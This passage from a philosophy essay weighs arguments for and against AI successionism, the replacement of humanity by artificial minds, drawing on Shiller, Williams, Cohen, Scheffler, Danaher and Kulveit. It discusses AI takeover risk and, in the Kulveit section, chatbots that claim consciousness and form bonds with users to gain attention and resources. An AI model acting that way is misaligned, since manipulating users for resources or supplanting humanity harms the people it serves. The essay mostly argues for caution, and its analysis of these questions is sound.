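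A strict total utilitarian can reply that these claims are outweighed when enough is at stake. If the future could contain a million good lives for every person alive today, protecting eight billion people instead of securing that future may look like favouritism. But this choice would rarely arise, because the successors could leave people the Earth and still have nearly everything else. Anyone who thinks that killing is necessary has to explain why the successors could not give up such a small share.

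Shiller's reply is better, because his plan does not kill anyone. The objection from living people's claims is therefore much weaker against a slow decline that people choose for themselves. The objection still applies to imposing a risk of death on people. If a company builds a powerful AI that has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. Even if the company hopes the AI would be a worthy successor, it has not asked the people it endangers whether they accept the risk.

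### Partiality and the charge of speciesism

*Speciesism* is the unjustified favouring of one's own species, by analogy with racism. According to Vox, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of it in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. Shiller similarly compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race.

Panickssery says she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, but she doesn't claim that only biological humans can have moral value. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently.

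Bernard Williams gave the best-known philosophical defence of this attitude in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He thought the comparison with racism failed because racists usually feel a need to support their prejudice with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas most of us treat the fact that someone is a human being as a reason to help them. He also thought we can be loyal to humanity without believing that we matter to the universe, since it is enough that we matter to one another.

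Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who arrive and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that if a human sided with them because their reasoning was impartial, it would be appropriate to ask which side that person was on.

A racist could also appeal to loyalty to his own group. He would be wrong to mistreat people of other races even if he believed nothing false about them, so this kind of loyalty must have limits. Parents may pay for their own child's piano lessons when other children have none, but they may not injure their child's rival before a competition. By the same standard, people may have children, keep what they need and decline to build their own replacements, but the fact that a conscious AI isn't human doesn't entitle them to torture it.

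This limited partiality is enough to resist the argument of Shiller, who asks people to give up something they already have. It is less useful for deciding how much of the universe people may claim. A species that wanted every galaxy for itself might be going too far, just as parents would be if they bought every piano in the country for one child.

### Reasons to keep what exists

Someone with no special loyalty to humanity might still object to replacing it. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. If only the amount of value mattered, a museum should dissolve a good painting if it could use the pigments to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought this reasoning treats the painting as a mere container of value. People also value some things because of a personal connection, as when someone would not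 exchange a grandmother's plain ring for a finer one.

Shiller considers a related objection, that we should preserve humanity for the sake of diversity, just as we preserve gorillas and blue whales. He replies that artificial beings could be far more diverse than people are, and that a token human population would be enough to preserve the species. This does not answer Cohen, who cares about the particular things that exist. For someone who values Welsh, a hundred new languages would not make up for its loss. A token population might not save Welsh either, because a living language needs more than a few speakers.

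A stronger reply is that Cohen's bias has limits. He did not think that we should keep every valuable thing at any cost, and he did not want to conserve injustice. If artificial lives were many times better than ours, the gain might outweigh the bias, and Cohen did not say how large the gain would have to be. It is also hard to say which existing things we would be preserving. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a century even if humanity survives, so we would mostly be preserving families, languages, customs and institutions. Successors who adopted some of these would preserve part of what Cohen valued.

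His view gives no reason to oppose new minds that live alongside people. Successors could settle empty planets without destroying anyone's way of life, just as a museum can hang a better painting on an empty wall without taking down another.

### People to come after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what we do depends on our confidence that others will live after us. He imagined knowing that you would live out your normal life but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He also discussed P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile and the last people are growing old. Although nobody in that story dies early, Scheffler expected that many people in such a world would lose interest in projects such as cancer research or reform, and perhaps in art and scholarship too.

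If Scheffler is right, Shiller underestimates the harm of a gradual and comfortable extinction. The last generations might have good food and pleasant company but still find that much of their work no longer seemed worth doing. This harm would begin as soon as people knew that humanity was ending. But Scheffler was conjecturing about how people would react, and in both of his cases nobody takes our place.

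The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses Scheffler's idea to reach the opposite conclusion. He agrees that our lives are more meaningful if human-like lives continue after we die, but he thinks artificial offspring could provide this continuation, which he calls a "collective afterlife".

Whether artificial offspring could take over a human project in a way that would satisfy us depends on the project. A mathematician might be happy to leave an unfinished proof to a machine that loved mathematics. A cancer researcher works for patients, and beings without bodies would never need a cure. Someone trying to keep a village's dialect alive probably wants children to speak it at home. Artificial offspring could therefore provide some of what Scheffler described if they took up our projects and cared about them, but very little if they lived well without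 any interest in those projects.

### Why successionist ideas spread

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) uses cultural evolution to explain why successionism appeals to people, and sets aside whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The prospect that machines will make human work and talent irrelevant is also sad, and it conflicts with the common belief that technological progress makes life better.

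Kulveit argues that ideas that relieve this tension tend to spread, whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves it very well, because it lets AI builders see themselves as heroes who are on the right side of history and creating a good future. Other ideas also relieve it, such as the belief that good people should build AI before bad people do.

The ideas behind such arguments already exist in the wider culture. Kulveit's examples include contempt for human cruelty, comparisons between loyalty to humanity and racism, and the idea that AIs are our children. Another is the claim in *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, by Barnett and two colleagues, that our only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. AI systems may also spread such ideas. Kulveit suggests that chatbots can gain attention and resources by claiming to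 be conscious and forming bonds with users, although developers have reasons to train them not to behave this way.

The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations rather than data about who holds these views. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development. A survey could check whether successionism is more common among them, but if it is, the reason might be that people who already held the view chose to work in AI.

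Even a correct explanation of why an idea spread would not show that the idea was false. A student might accept Darwin's theory to rebel against her parents, but the fossils would be just as good evidence for it. The explanation can, however, affect how much the idea's popularity counts as evidence. If successionism would spread equally well whether it was true or false, its popularity in AI labs is no evidence either way, and we have to judge the arguments directly.

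A successionist can explain away partiality just as easily, because evolution probably favoured ancestors who were loyal to their own group. One commenter on the essay argued that someone could write a very similar account of concern about AI safety, and that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar worries about how pessimism about AI spreads.

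He gives his objections to successionism in an appendix. One is that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for the much stronger claim that the likely forms of succession would be good. Another is that humanity is far from the limits of its own wisdom and should improve before deciding whether to hand over to successors.

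Waiting would sacrifice very little value even by Shiller's standard, as long as humanity survived the wait. If a successor civilisation could last a billion years and was equally valuable throughout, a delay of a thousand years would lose one millionth of the total. A one-in-a-million increase in the chance that the successors would be good would make up for that loss. But if people disappear and the successors then turn out to be unconscious or cruel, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.
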